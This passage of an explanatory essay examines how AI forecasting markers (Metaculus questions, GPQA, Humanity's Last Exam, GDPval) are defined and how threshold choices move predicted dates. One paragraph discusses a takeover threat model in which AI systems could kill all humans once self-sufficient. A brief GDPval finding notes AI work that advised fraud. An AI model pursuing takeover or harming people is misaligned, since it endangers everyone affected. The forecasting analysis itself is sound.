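# Defining a measurable marker for human-level graduate work by AI, and how the definition changes forecast dates

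## What counts as graduate-level work, and what a forecasting question needs

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) would match people at intellectual work. Any forecast of when it will arrive depends on a marker, an observable event or test result chosen to represent a level of ability, and changing the marker can move the predicted date by years. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast future events, showed a median date of 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first "general" one. (A median date is the date by which a forecaster or group gives an event a 50% chance.) About 1,800 people had answered the first question and about 1,900 the second. The 38-month gap mostly reflects the harder conditions Metaculus set for general AI. For weakly general AI, the human standard was a typical college graduate,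 as The Decoder reported in 2023.

### Three meanings of graduate-level work

The word "graduate" is ambiguous about the level of study. In Britain a graduate is anyone with a first degree, while at an American university "graduate-level" means master's or doctoral study. The kind of work causes more confusion. People use "graduate-level" to describe answering exam questions, doing the tasks of a profession that recruits graduates, and doing original research. An AI system can succeed at one of these well before it succeeds at another.

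In an examination, someone else has chosen the question, supplied the necessary information and written down the answer. Marking is quick, and researchers can give the same paper to people and machines. The measured score of a stated group of people on the same tasks is called the human baseline. Without it, a score is hard to interpret, since 70% on a chemistry paper is a poor result if doctoral students average 90% and a remarkable one if they average 35%. Such tests can measure more than book knowledge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes a scheme by Dan Hendrycks and others that uses a well-educated adult as its standard and adapts psychological tests to ten areas of cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 model scored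 27% and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored 57%, with serious weaknesses in long-term memory.

Professional work comes with less help. A trainee auditor receives incomplete accounts, asks the client for the missing documents, and produces a file that a senior colleague may accept, correct or reject. Several quite different files could be acceptable, so an expert has to judge the file instead of checking it against an answer key. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a marker of this type, the "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. According to the essay *agi (disambiguation)*, Nilsson meant it to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

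In original research, nobody knows the answer in advance, and the researcher also has to choose a question worth asking. Sarma and colleagues describe the corresponding AI milestone as a system that does new science at or above the level of a human expert, from forming a hypothesis to designing and running the experiment. Judging success can take years, because other scientists have to check the result and decide whether it matters.

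These abilities tend to go together in people, so an employer can treat a degree as a fair sign that a recruit will learn the job. The inference is weaker for machines. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI agents surpassed human experts on one-shot tasks but succeeded less often on open-ended, long-running projects. Cotra attributed the difference to weaknesses in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. Newer models will have changed the size of that gap, but a test of one-shot answers cannot measure it.

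### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question names an event, a period and resolution criteria, which are the written conditions under which the organiser declares the question answered. A forecaster answers a yes-or-no question ("Will X happen before 1 January 2030?") with a single probability, and a date question ("When will X happen?") with a probability distribution, which divides 100% among the possible dates. Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 25% chance of happening by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2031 and 75% by the end of 2038. The median is then the end of 2031, and the lower and upper quartiles are the ends of 2028 and 2038. The last 25% covers all later dates and the possibility that the event never happens. The median means that the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to happen by the end of 2031, not that they predict it will happen that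 year.

Metaculus's community forecast is a median of its members' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. In late October the quartiles for general AI were 26 March 2028 and October 2036, with the later quartile much further from the median than the earlier one. For weakly general AI they were 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The earlier of those dates had already passed. Some members may not have updated their forecasts, but forecasting a past date can also be reasonable, because Metaculus uses the date on which a system met the conditions, even if conclusive evidence arrives later. By early December the median for *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* was 15 April 2030, almost seven months earlier than in October, although the question's wording had not changed.

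Metaculus settles a question only by its resolution criteria, which override any conflicting background text. It describes the criteria as "akin to a legal contract" between the people who have agreed to have their forecasts scored. Administrators resolve a question as "ambiguous" if the facts remain unclear, for instance because news reports conflict, and annul it if the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them. Nobody receives a score in either case, so a badly written question can waste years of forecasts.

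### From a vague question to a checkable one

A useful check on wording is the clairvoyance test, which Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because people who knew everything about 2050 could still disagree about what counts as "decline". Metaculus suggests replacing it with several narrower questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies by 2050.

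Wording that looks precise can also fail. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made primarily of cultured animal product for less than $100. The bet had a deadline, a price and an observable event. But *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts that near the deadline it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly, and an arbiter had to settle the terms.

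Now take "When will AI do graduate-level chemistry?" The writer of the question first has to pick one of the three meanings, here the examination. Next come the paper, the group of people who provide the baseline, the passing score, the working conditions and a source for the result. An invented version might read:

"On what date before 1 January 2040 will a single AI system first score at least 65% on the University of X's unpublished 100-question chemistry examination? The system must work without human help and finish within three hours, and the university must publish the result. The threshold is the average score of 50 doctoral students who sat the same examination under the same time limit. If the university withdraws the examination before any system reaches 65%, Metaculus will annul the question."

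A clairvoyant could answer that. Forecasters call the process of turning a vague idea into conditions that someone can check operationalisation, and here it has left out most of chemistry. Nobody has to handle a flask, notice a contaminated sample or decide which reaction is worth studying. If the writer had picked the professional meaning, the event might have been a panel of practising chemists accepting 65 out of 100 safety assessments without knowing who wrote them. The median date would very probably have been different, even though the vague question was the same.

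Companies often publish forecasts that still need this treatment. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at least matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first defines the prediction in measurable terms, then gives reasons to doubt it. The predicted period has now arrived, and "matching a Nobel Prize winner" could mean doing as well as one on a hard examination, in a year of laboratory work or in making a discovery.

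### Artificial general intelligence and transformative AI

The AGI in that title stands for artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI with broad, roughly human-level ability. The term has several definitions, so a date for AGI means little unless readers know whose definition it uses. OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is closest to the professional meaning of graduate-level work, but much broader because it covers the whole economy.

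The charter's wording would cause problems as resolution criteria. "Humans" could refer to average workers or to the best in each field. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. If AI systems outperformed people in 60 out of 100 occupations, and those 60 paid 40% of all wages, the systems would pass the threshold by occupations but not by wages. People have already disagreed about whether a model meets the definition. Around the turn of 2026, the writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model from Anthropic, at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed because people could still do useful cognitive work that the model could not, such as running a vending machine at a profit. OpenAI has not clarified the definition since. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity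 but did not define AGI.

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society or economic growth is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI, and note that forecasters often use a tenfold acceleration in economic growth as its measure. The term is defined by effects, so it can apply to AI that lacks many human abilities but not to highly capable AI that nobody uses.

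### Capability, deployment and social change

Much apparent disagreement about dates comes from mixing up ability and effects. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: capability, deployment and societal transformation. In the first, a system with the ability exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it. In the second, people have built that ability into widely used products or ways of working. In the third, it measurably affects things like productivity, labour markets or national security. In the auditor's case, an AI system that completes a sound audit file in a trial has shown capability. Deployment would mean that accountancy firms routinely give it their files, and a fall in the number of trainee auditors across the country would be a change in society.

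AI researchers typically forecast capability, while economists forecast economic transformation. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045", and point out that they may both be right. That would require firms to take at least 15 years to turn a working system into a visible effect on jobs. Such a delay is quite believable, because productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. A similar lag would put the effects of a 2030 system between 2050 and 2070.

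AI may well spread faster than electricity did. Companies can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Sarma and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. An economist who accepts those points and still says 2045 may doubt that the capability will exist by 2030. Asking both people for a date at each stage would show whether this is the case. Some disagreement will remain, because people with similar training and a shared definition often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

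### Checkable and relevant

A marker has to be checkable, so that people who disagreed beforehand can agree afterwards on whether the event happened. It also has to track what people care about. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call these requirements rigor and relevance and describe a trade-off between them. They say that questions someone can settle cleanly and soon are often of doubtful relevance, while clearly relevant questions are hard to settle or take decades.

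Practical constraints push forecasting questions towards measures that are easy to check. Metaculus's policy is to reject any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they judge it important enough. Checking a published test score fits easily within that limit, unlike studying whether graduates' work has changed. Accountants can also verify profits, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to systems that could earn $100 billion in profits, according to *agi (disambiguation)*. But profits also depend on prices, competitors and the cost of computing, so a company could reach that figure with modest systems and many customers.

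Small choices in defining a marker can also stop it from measuring what it was meant to measure. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of asking when AI could automate 100% of jobs. A few odd occupations might remain unautomated for uninteresting reasons, so changing the figure to 99.999% could produce a very different answer. Another of its examples is the first superhuman player of the video game Angry Birds. So few people were working on the problem that the date depended mainly on whether anyone competent would work on it, and a forecast of the date gave little information about how hard the game was for AI.

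For people worried about AI taking over the world, Cotra proposes the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems, with the chips, power plants and robots they need, that could keep copying themselves if every human died. The milestone bears directly on the worry because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would shut themselves down too. But it is hard to check. Cotra expects a period in which humans still do scattered jobs in the supply chain and nobody can tell how replaceable they are.

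Researchers have also tried to measure how relevant a forecasting question is. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, most of them experts on AI and existential risk, and turned their suggested warning signs into 75 checkable questions. They then asked eight forecasters with strong records how far the answers would shift their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and weighted each shift by how likely the forecasters thought the event was. A popular question about parity between human and machine intelligence scored 0.14% of the maximum possible. The best question from the interviews, about an AI-caused disaster with many deaths and an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting websites.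 Eight people is a very small sample, and the result applies only to extinction risk. A ministry planning university places might well find the parity question more useful than the disaster question.

Karger and colleagues propose using a cluster of indicators that overlap as little as possible, each of which can be checked on its own and is linked to the outcome in a different way. For graduate work, the cluster might contain an exam score, the share of finished professional tasks that employers accept, and the number of new graduates that firms hire. Forecasters would then give three dates instead of one, and the gaps between them would show how long forecasters expect good marks to take to lead to useful work, and useful work to affect jobs.

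## Using examinations as the marker

Examinations are convenient markers because a pass is easy to recognise. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini contrasts a prediction that AI will be as smart as people with PhDs, which nothing could refute, with a prediction that an AI system will pass Berkeley's PhD qualifying exam. To test the second prediction, someone still has to set the exam, give it to the system and mark the answers. Someone writing a forecasting question can either describe an ideal examination and hope that somebody holds it, or use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers already run on new models.

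### Metaculus's parity question

*Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), a question opened on Metaculus on 1 December 2016, describes an ideal examination in which one machine competes with three graduate students. (Anthony is the author's user name.) The students come from physics, mathematics and computer science, one from each, and all attend universities that a recognised list ranks in the top 25 for research. Three expert interviewers, who have no say in choosing the students, put the same questions to all four candidates over two hours and are supposed to pick questions that favour the students. Candidates may use the internet but may not consult other people, and a disinterested third party marks the answers without knowing who gave them. The question resolves as yes if the machine outscores at least two of the three students before 2040.

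The result of the examination depends only on the marks, not on whether the machine seems human. Even careful readers have missed this, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who described the examination as basically a Turing test in Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021).

The pass mark is lower than it may sound. If the machine and the three students are equally able, the machine has a 50% chance of passing, because it only needs to come first or second out of four. If Anthony had required it to beat all three students, the chance would be 25%. The wording also doesn't limit the number of attempts. A machine with a 20% chance of passing each examination would have a 67% chance of passing at least one of five independent examinations.

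On the other hand, the students are doctoral students at leading universities, who would do much better on technical questions than the typical college graduate in Metaculus's question about weakly general AI. But they are also specialists, which helps a machine with broad knowledge. Suppose each of three subjects carries a third of the marks, and each student scores 85% in their own subject and 45% in the other two, for a total of 58%. A machine that scores 60% in every subject beats them all, although each student knows their own field far better.

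The interviewers could undo that advantage, because they can choose any questions that favour the students. This is probably the hardest condition for the machine to meet. A few questions about what was happening in a photograph might have been enough in 2016, but interviewers in late 2026 would have to search harder. They could try ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the player must work out the goal without written instructions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it under the standard set-up and 99.9% under one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The model also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

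The two-hour limit helps the machine because a fast system can draft and check several answers while a student is still reading the question, and because the exam can't include tasks that take a week. The electronic format removes any physical work, although the machine has to handle images and speech if the interviewers use them. Blind marking stops a marker from favouring either side, but it doesn't make the questions fairer.

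The wording of the internet condition hasn't changed since 2016, but its meaning has. Internet access then meant search engines and reference works. The rules forbid candidates to consult other humans and assume that the competing machine isn't available online, but they don't mention other AI systems. Read literally, they would let a student in 2026 put every question to a public chatbot. The machine would then have to outscore two good students who each had help from a recent AI model, which is much harder than outscoring the students alone.

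Forecasters have had little doubt about the outcome. In October 2024 the community forecast was 98%. The 1,386 individual forecasts had a median of 97.5% and a mean of 83.2%, so a minority must have put the chance far lower. The community forecast was 96% in September 2025 and again that November, by which time about 2,800 people had taken part. The fall from 98% to 96% roughly halved the odds, from 49:1 to 24:1, though some of that may be rounding.

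### Waiting for someone to hold the examination

The question was still open in November 2025 because no machine had passed the examination as described, and nobody had held it. Someone would have to recruit three interviewers, three students and a marker, write two hours of questions and get access to a leading model. This isn't expensive by the standards of AI research, but Metaculus doesn't organise examinations and the forecasters have no duty to. An AI company could easily pay for one, but would gain little publicity from beating two out of three graduate students when newer tests are much harder. A well-publicised contest would also give developers one more score to optimise for, which is an argument against holding it.

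Anthony partly anticipated the difficulty by asking forecasters to assume that someone will administer the test before 2040. The 96% is therefore best read as the chance that a machine would pass if somebody ran the examination, with little or no allowance for the possibility that nobody does. It is less clear what Metaculus would do if nobody had run it by 2040, but under its general rules it would probably annul the question, regardless of how accurate the forecasts were.

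A copy of the question on Manifold, a website where people trade on future events with play money, has a rule for this case. *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* sets the deadline ten years earlier. It resolves as yes if a machine passes before 2030, and as no if a leading system takes the test in 2029 and fails. Otherwise, it resolves to the author's estimate, as a percentage, of the chance that an existing system could pass. The author has promised not to trade. The copy also bans candidates from consulting other AI systems and requires the organisers to try to remove AI-written answers from search results, which closes the gap in the internet condition.

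The price was 74% in both April 2025 and May 2026. The missing decade may not account for the 22-point gap from Metaculus's 96%, because the fallback rule makes the two figures measure different things. Suppose traders see a 10% chance that somebody holds the examination in time and a machine passes, a 5% chance that a machine fails in 2029, and an 85% chance of neither. If they expect the author to settle the market at 75% in that last case, a fair price is 10% plus 85% of 75%, or about 74%. So the price could be 74% even if traders thought it very unlikely that any machine would sit the test. Only 32 people had traded, which may also explain why the price hadn't moved in 13 months.

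Other forecasts also depend on the parity question. Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* copies a Metaculus question that defines progress as surprisingly sudden if the parity odds at least triple within two months. Tripling the odds raises a forecast of 60% to about 82%, but a forecast of 96% only to 98.6%. A few hundred people updating old forecasts could cause the smaller rise, so the question stops being a useful measure of surprise once nearly everyone agrees on the answer.

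A bet on university examinations avoided most of these problems by naming a marker and a set of existing papers. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a midterm paper from a course at George Mason University and graded it a D. Caplan then bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn A grades on at least five of six such papers by January 2029. GPT-4 earned an A on the same midterm in March 2023, almost six years before the deadline. The bet also had weaknesses that the parity question doesn't. Caplan knew which answers came from a machine, had money at stake and was the only judge of what deserved an A. An undergraduate midterm in one subject is also a much lower standard than a contest with doctoral students.

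### Four written benchmarks

Benchmarks remove the need to wait, because developers and independent testers run them on almost every new model. But benchmark designers have to guess in advance what will still be difficult, while the parity question's interviewers can write new questions to suit the machine in front of them. Over time, leading systems score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, which researchers call saturation.

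MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is the oldest of the four. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published it in 2020, using about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students had gathered the questions from freely available sources, including practice papers for real examinations. The subjects range from school mathematics to professional law and medicine, so only part of the test is at graduate level. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 90%. They based this partly on top candidates' marks in the real examinations and partly on guesswork, not on the results of experts who had sat the whole test. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, and Google reported just over 90% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) noted that leading models were scoring over 90% by January 2025, and that the test had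 lost most of its value for comparing them. It is still one condition in Metaculus's question about general AI.

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is narrower and harder. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, all written by specialists. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports the human scores. Experts who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were working towards one, scored 65%. Their score rises to 74% if questions where they later identified clear mistakes are left out. Highly skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out in 2023.

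Most published scores now refer to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. The 65% baseline doesn't apply to Diamond, because the experts who checked these questions got them all right by definition. A fair baseline has to come from new people. OpenAI recruited a group, all with PhDs, who scored about 70%, and reported in September 2024 that its o1 model had done better.

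*GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on 1 September 2026 with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. The top two scores differ by half a question out of 198, which is possible only because testers average several runs. With so few questions, random variation is about 1.5 percentage points, so the ranking means very little. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

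The choice of threshold can move the date by more than a year on a single test. A question set at the PhD holders' 70% would have resolved by September 2024, while one set at 95% would not have resolved until about February 2026, when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Either threshold is defensible, since 70% represents typical expert performance and 95% represents near-perfect command of the test, which no measured group of people has shown.

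SuperGPQA extends the idea to subjects that other benchmarks neglect, such as agriculture and light industry. The research group M-A-P and ByteDance assembled 26,529 questions from 285 graduate-level subfields, with at least 50 in each. According to *SuperGPQA* (2025), experts who had or were working towards PhDs picked the source material, mostly textbook problems and worked questions from websites. Students at leading Chinese universities then translated the questions or rewrote them as multiple choice. Software and several AI models flagged suspicious items, and experts with full web access spent over 30 minutes reworking each one.

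The best early score was 61.82%, by DeepSeek-R1. The paper's experiments compare models with one another. A human baseline would need specialists from 285 subfields, and its designers would have to decide whether a soil scientist, for example, answers only the questions on soil. That choice would affect the baseline far more than any detail of the marking, since a person who knows one subfield well might still do little better than guess across all the questions.

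The overall average can also hide weak results in the smaller disciplines. Science, engineering and medicine supply 77% of the questions, while sociology has only 143. A system that scored 90% in those three disciplines and 50% in everything else would average 81%. It would meet an 80% threshold for "graduate-level knowledge across 285 disciplines" while getting half the law, history and education questions wrong. A question writer who cares about breadth should set a minimum score for each discipline as well as an average.

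### Humanity's Last Exam

The fourth benchmark was an attempt to write an examination that would last. Phan, Gatti, Hendrycks and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, collected questions from nearly 1,000 specialists in 50 countries and offered $500,000 in prizes. The examination has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew. Mathematics makes up 45% of the 2,158 text-only questions, according to *ReThinker* (2026). Nature published the benchmark in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

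Contributors could submit a question only if the leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, failed to answer it correctly. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of them produced a question that the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped improve these questions, and organisers and trained experts approved the final set.

This procedure makes the first scores easy to misread. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. But about 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so blind guessing on those alone would earn up to 4.8% of the marks. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below that because the organisers had removed the questions those models got right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design, and warn against reading much into small changes near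 zero. An early rise from 3% to 8% might therefore reflect only that a newer model had different weaknesses from the models used as filters.

Scores then rose quickly, though not as quickly as some people expected. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025, and 14 Metaculus forecasters expected a best score of 64.6% by then (Metaculus, *What will be the best score by an AI*, 2025). On 2 February 2026 the top score on the Center for AI Safety's own dashboard was 38.3%, by Gemini 3 Pro, according to the forecasting website Good Judgment Open (2026). By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 57.2% with tools. Some of the increase may come from the tools, which can include web search and calculation software, so a question writer should state whether a system may use them.

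It is hard to say what score would match a human. Hendrycks suggested that once models pass 50%, it is safe to say they have matched humans in this respect (Fortune, 2025). GPT-6 Astra has already met that standard. But the 50% threshold is a judgement, not an average score from people who sat the exam. *ReThinker* puts human experts above 90%, a figure that is difficult to use without knowing who the experts were and which questions they answered. A score of 90% is believable if each expert answered only questions in their own narrow speciality. No single person could come close to it on the whole exam, because the questions range from hummingbird anatomy to the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew.

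If human level means the level of one educated person working alone, a forecaster could reasonably say that AI passed it on Humanity's Last Exam almost immediately. But AI may still be well short of a panel of specialists who each answer in their own field.

### Guessing, wrong answers and leaked questions

Multiple-choice scores include marks for luck. Suppose a candidate knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses blindly among *n* options on the rest. The expected score *s* is

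*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*) / *n*

and so

*k* = (*s* − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*).

On GPQA, which has four options per question, the outsiders' 34% corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers, GPT-4's 39% to knowing 19%, and the experts' 65% to knowing 53%. SuperGPQA has an average of 9.67 options, so guessing adds much less, and DeepSeek-R1's 61.82% corresponds to about 57%. The formula is crude because people rarely guess blindly. A candidate with enough partial knowledge to rule out two of four options will guess right half the time. Still, the formula shows why 40% is a very low threshold on a four-option test but a much higher one on a test with short written answers.

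Near the top of the scale, mistakes in the answer key matter more than luck. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam had specialists from leading American universities audit samples of 200 questions and gave the original authors a chance to reply. They finally estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the published answers. In a separate check on biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer counted as disagreement. One cause was that the original reviewers didn't have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

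When reviewers disagree with the answer key, the key isn't always wrong. Phan and colleagues describe cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter and the others didn't. A perfect candidate could score 100% if the key is right in every dispute, but only about 85% if the reviewers are, and an AI system could then score higher only by reproducing the key's mistakes. In that case, a forecasting question with a threshold of 90% might never resolve as yes, however good the models became, or might resolve as yes only because a model had seen the answer key. It would be safer to choose a threshold below the range in which the key is in doubt, or to count only questions that have passed an independent audit.

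A model's training data can include an exam's answers because it covers much of the public internet, a problem researchers call contamination. It is hard to detect from correct answers, because they could come from knowledge or memory, but wrong answers can be more revealing. The SuperGPQA team at first accepted solutions from exercise websites and later found that many were mistaken. GPT-4o, o1-mini and Google's Gemini Flash frequently gave the same wrong answers as the websites, with the same faulty working. Models that had reasoned independently would have been unlikely to agree with the websites so often. The team began to treat a question as suspect if several models chose the same wrong option.

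This is good evidence that the models had memorised some exercises, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. To see how large the effect could be, suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a paper, and 20% of the paper has leaked. If it gets all the leaked questions right and 60% of the others, it scores 68%. On the invented chemistry examination in the previous section, where the threshold was 65%, the leak alone would have changed the outcome from no to yes. That example used an unpublished paper to prevent this.

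Humanity's Last Exam keeps a private set of questions for comparison. If a model scored 70% on the public questions and 58% on private ones of equal difficulty, the 12-point gap would be a reasonable estimate of how much the public score was inflated. The organisers also looked for questions that a model could answer with a search engine but not without one, and removed those that were easy to find on the web. Leading models had similar scores before and after the removal. This suggests that easily searchable questions contributed little to scores at the time, but the comparison did not cover later models, which may have trained on the published questions.

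Scores can also depend on who runs the test. Developers often publish their own benchmark results and can choose the settings. The research group Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond itself under standard conditions and compares its results with the developers' figures.

### What a high score leaves out

An article from the University of Sydney (2026) argues that an examination measures only an AI system's performance on that test. In its example, a model that does well on the bar exam can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions, but may not be able to counsel a nervous client or exercise judgement when the facts are unclear.

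The example is fair, but the general claim goes too far. A model that does well on new, unpublished questions has shown that it can apply its knowledge to unfamiliar problems, which is also useful outside examinations. Still, examinations leave out several parts of graduate work.

Examinations do not test whether a candidate can choose a problem. Humanity's Last Exam prohibits open-ended questions and requires short, verifiable answers. A candidate answering the question about the hummingbird's tail bone only has to know, or work out, how many tendons it supports, whereas whoever first studied the bone had to notice it and decide that it was worth describing. Phan and colleagues write that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not by itself suggest an ability to do research independently.

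Examination results are also weak evidence of the ability to do long work. A doctoral project lasts for years, while the parity question allows two hours for the whole paper, and GPQA's outsiders spent a little over half an hour on each question. Small error rates are hard to detect in tasks this short. If a system gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, it will complete a five-step examination question 95% of the time, but a 100-step project only 37% of the time.

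That calculation assumes that the system never catches its own mistakes. If it noticed and fixed nine out of ten, the error rate per step would fall to 0.1%, and it would finish the 100-step project 90% of the time. So on long projects, the ability to correct errors can matter more than a few extra points of accuracy. Ordinary examinations barely test this ability, since the candidate hands in an answer and never learns whether it was wrong.

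Humanity's Last Exam does provide some indirect evidence, because its organisers asked each model how confident it was in its answers. The early models, from 2024 and early 2025, were badly overconfident. For every one, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was more than 70 percentage points, roughly as if a model had claimed to be 85% sure of answers that were right 10% of the time. A person that overconfident would have little reason to check their work. The questions were ones that such models were known to fail, so the figure exaggerates their overconfidence in general use.

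Later results suggest that examination scores and practical ability still rise at different rates. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with checkable answers, according to the AGI Society. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where a model has to operate a computer. The percentages come from different scales, so the gap doesn't measure how much the model still has to improve. But no one could have predicted the OSWorld score from the mathematics score alone.

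## Using professional tasks as the marker

Some benchmarks replace exam questions with work assignments, such as a price quotation, a legal memo or a video advertisement. The AI system submits finished work, and experts or software judge whether it is good enough. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared three of these benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and found top scores of 74%, 30% and 4%. The scores vary this widely even though all three test paid work, so anyone using one as a marker needs to know how its designers chose the tasks and defined success.

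### How OpenAI built GDPval

The 74% comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI designed to cover a wide range of office work. The researchers began with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mainly on a computer. They used GPT-4o to classify as digital or non-digital the tasks listed for each occupation in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with frequent and important tasks counting for more. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

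OpenAI then recruited practitioners, averaging 14 years' experience, to write assignments based on their own work. Each assignment has a request, usually some reference files, and the practitioner's finished version. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to look up World Health Organization standards online and then prepare a quotation from a price list. There are 30 assignments for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, and at least three experts reviewed each one. The average assignment takes a professional about seven hours.

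The practitioners matched their assignments to O\*NET's task lists so that the set would cover each occupation broadly. But GDPval has the same number of assignments for every occupation, however many people work in it, and omits non-digital tasks, which can make up to 40% of a qualifying job. A score of 74% therefore doesn't mean AI can do 74% of the work in those occupations.

For grading, OpenAI used a public subset of 220 assignments, five per occupation. Other experts in the same occupation saw the request and ranked the unlabelled pieces of work, taking more than an hour on average for each comparison. Each model attempted every assignment three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because models have recognisable habits, such as Grok occasionally referring to itself by name.

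### Wins, ties and losses

GDPval's main score is the share of comparisons in which the expert judged the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first round, published in October 2025, with 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Newer models have probably scored higher.

A score of 50% is too low a threshold for saying that AI matches professionals, because the score counts ties as well as wins. If AI and human work are equally good and the experts call 14% of comparisons a tie, the AI will win half of the remaining 86%, so its score will be 43% plus 14%, or 57%. A model that scored exactly 50% with the same share of ties would win 36% of comparisons and lose 50%.

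Counting ties can also change how far apart two models seem. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 71% (50% wins and 21% ties), three points behind GPT-5.2 Pro, but it was ten points behind on wins alone. A forecasting question about when AI will "beat professionals on GDPval" has to specify whether ties count.

Work that loses a comparison may still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate a sample of the assignments that GPT-5 had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23% of ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. This fits the finding that human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. A small lead over professionals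 could easily disappear with a different set of graders.

Even a well-made task list goes out of date. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of GDPval's tasks are set at a time that has now passed. One is to write a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened. They also point out that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs its own version of GDPval in which an AI judge compares models with one another. Since this version includes no human work, it cannot show whether a model has matched professionals.

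### Whole freelance projects

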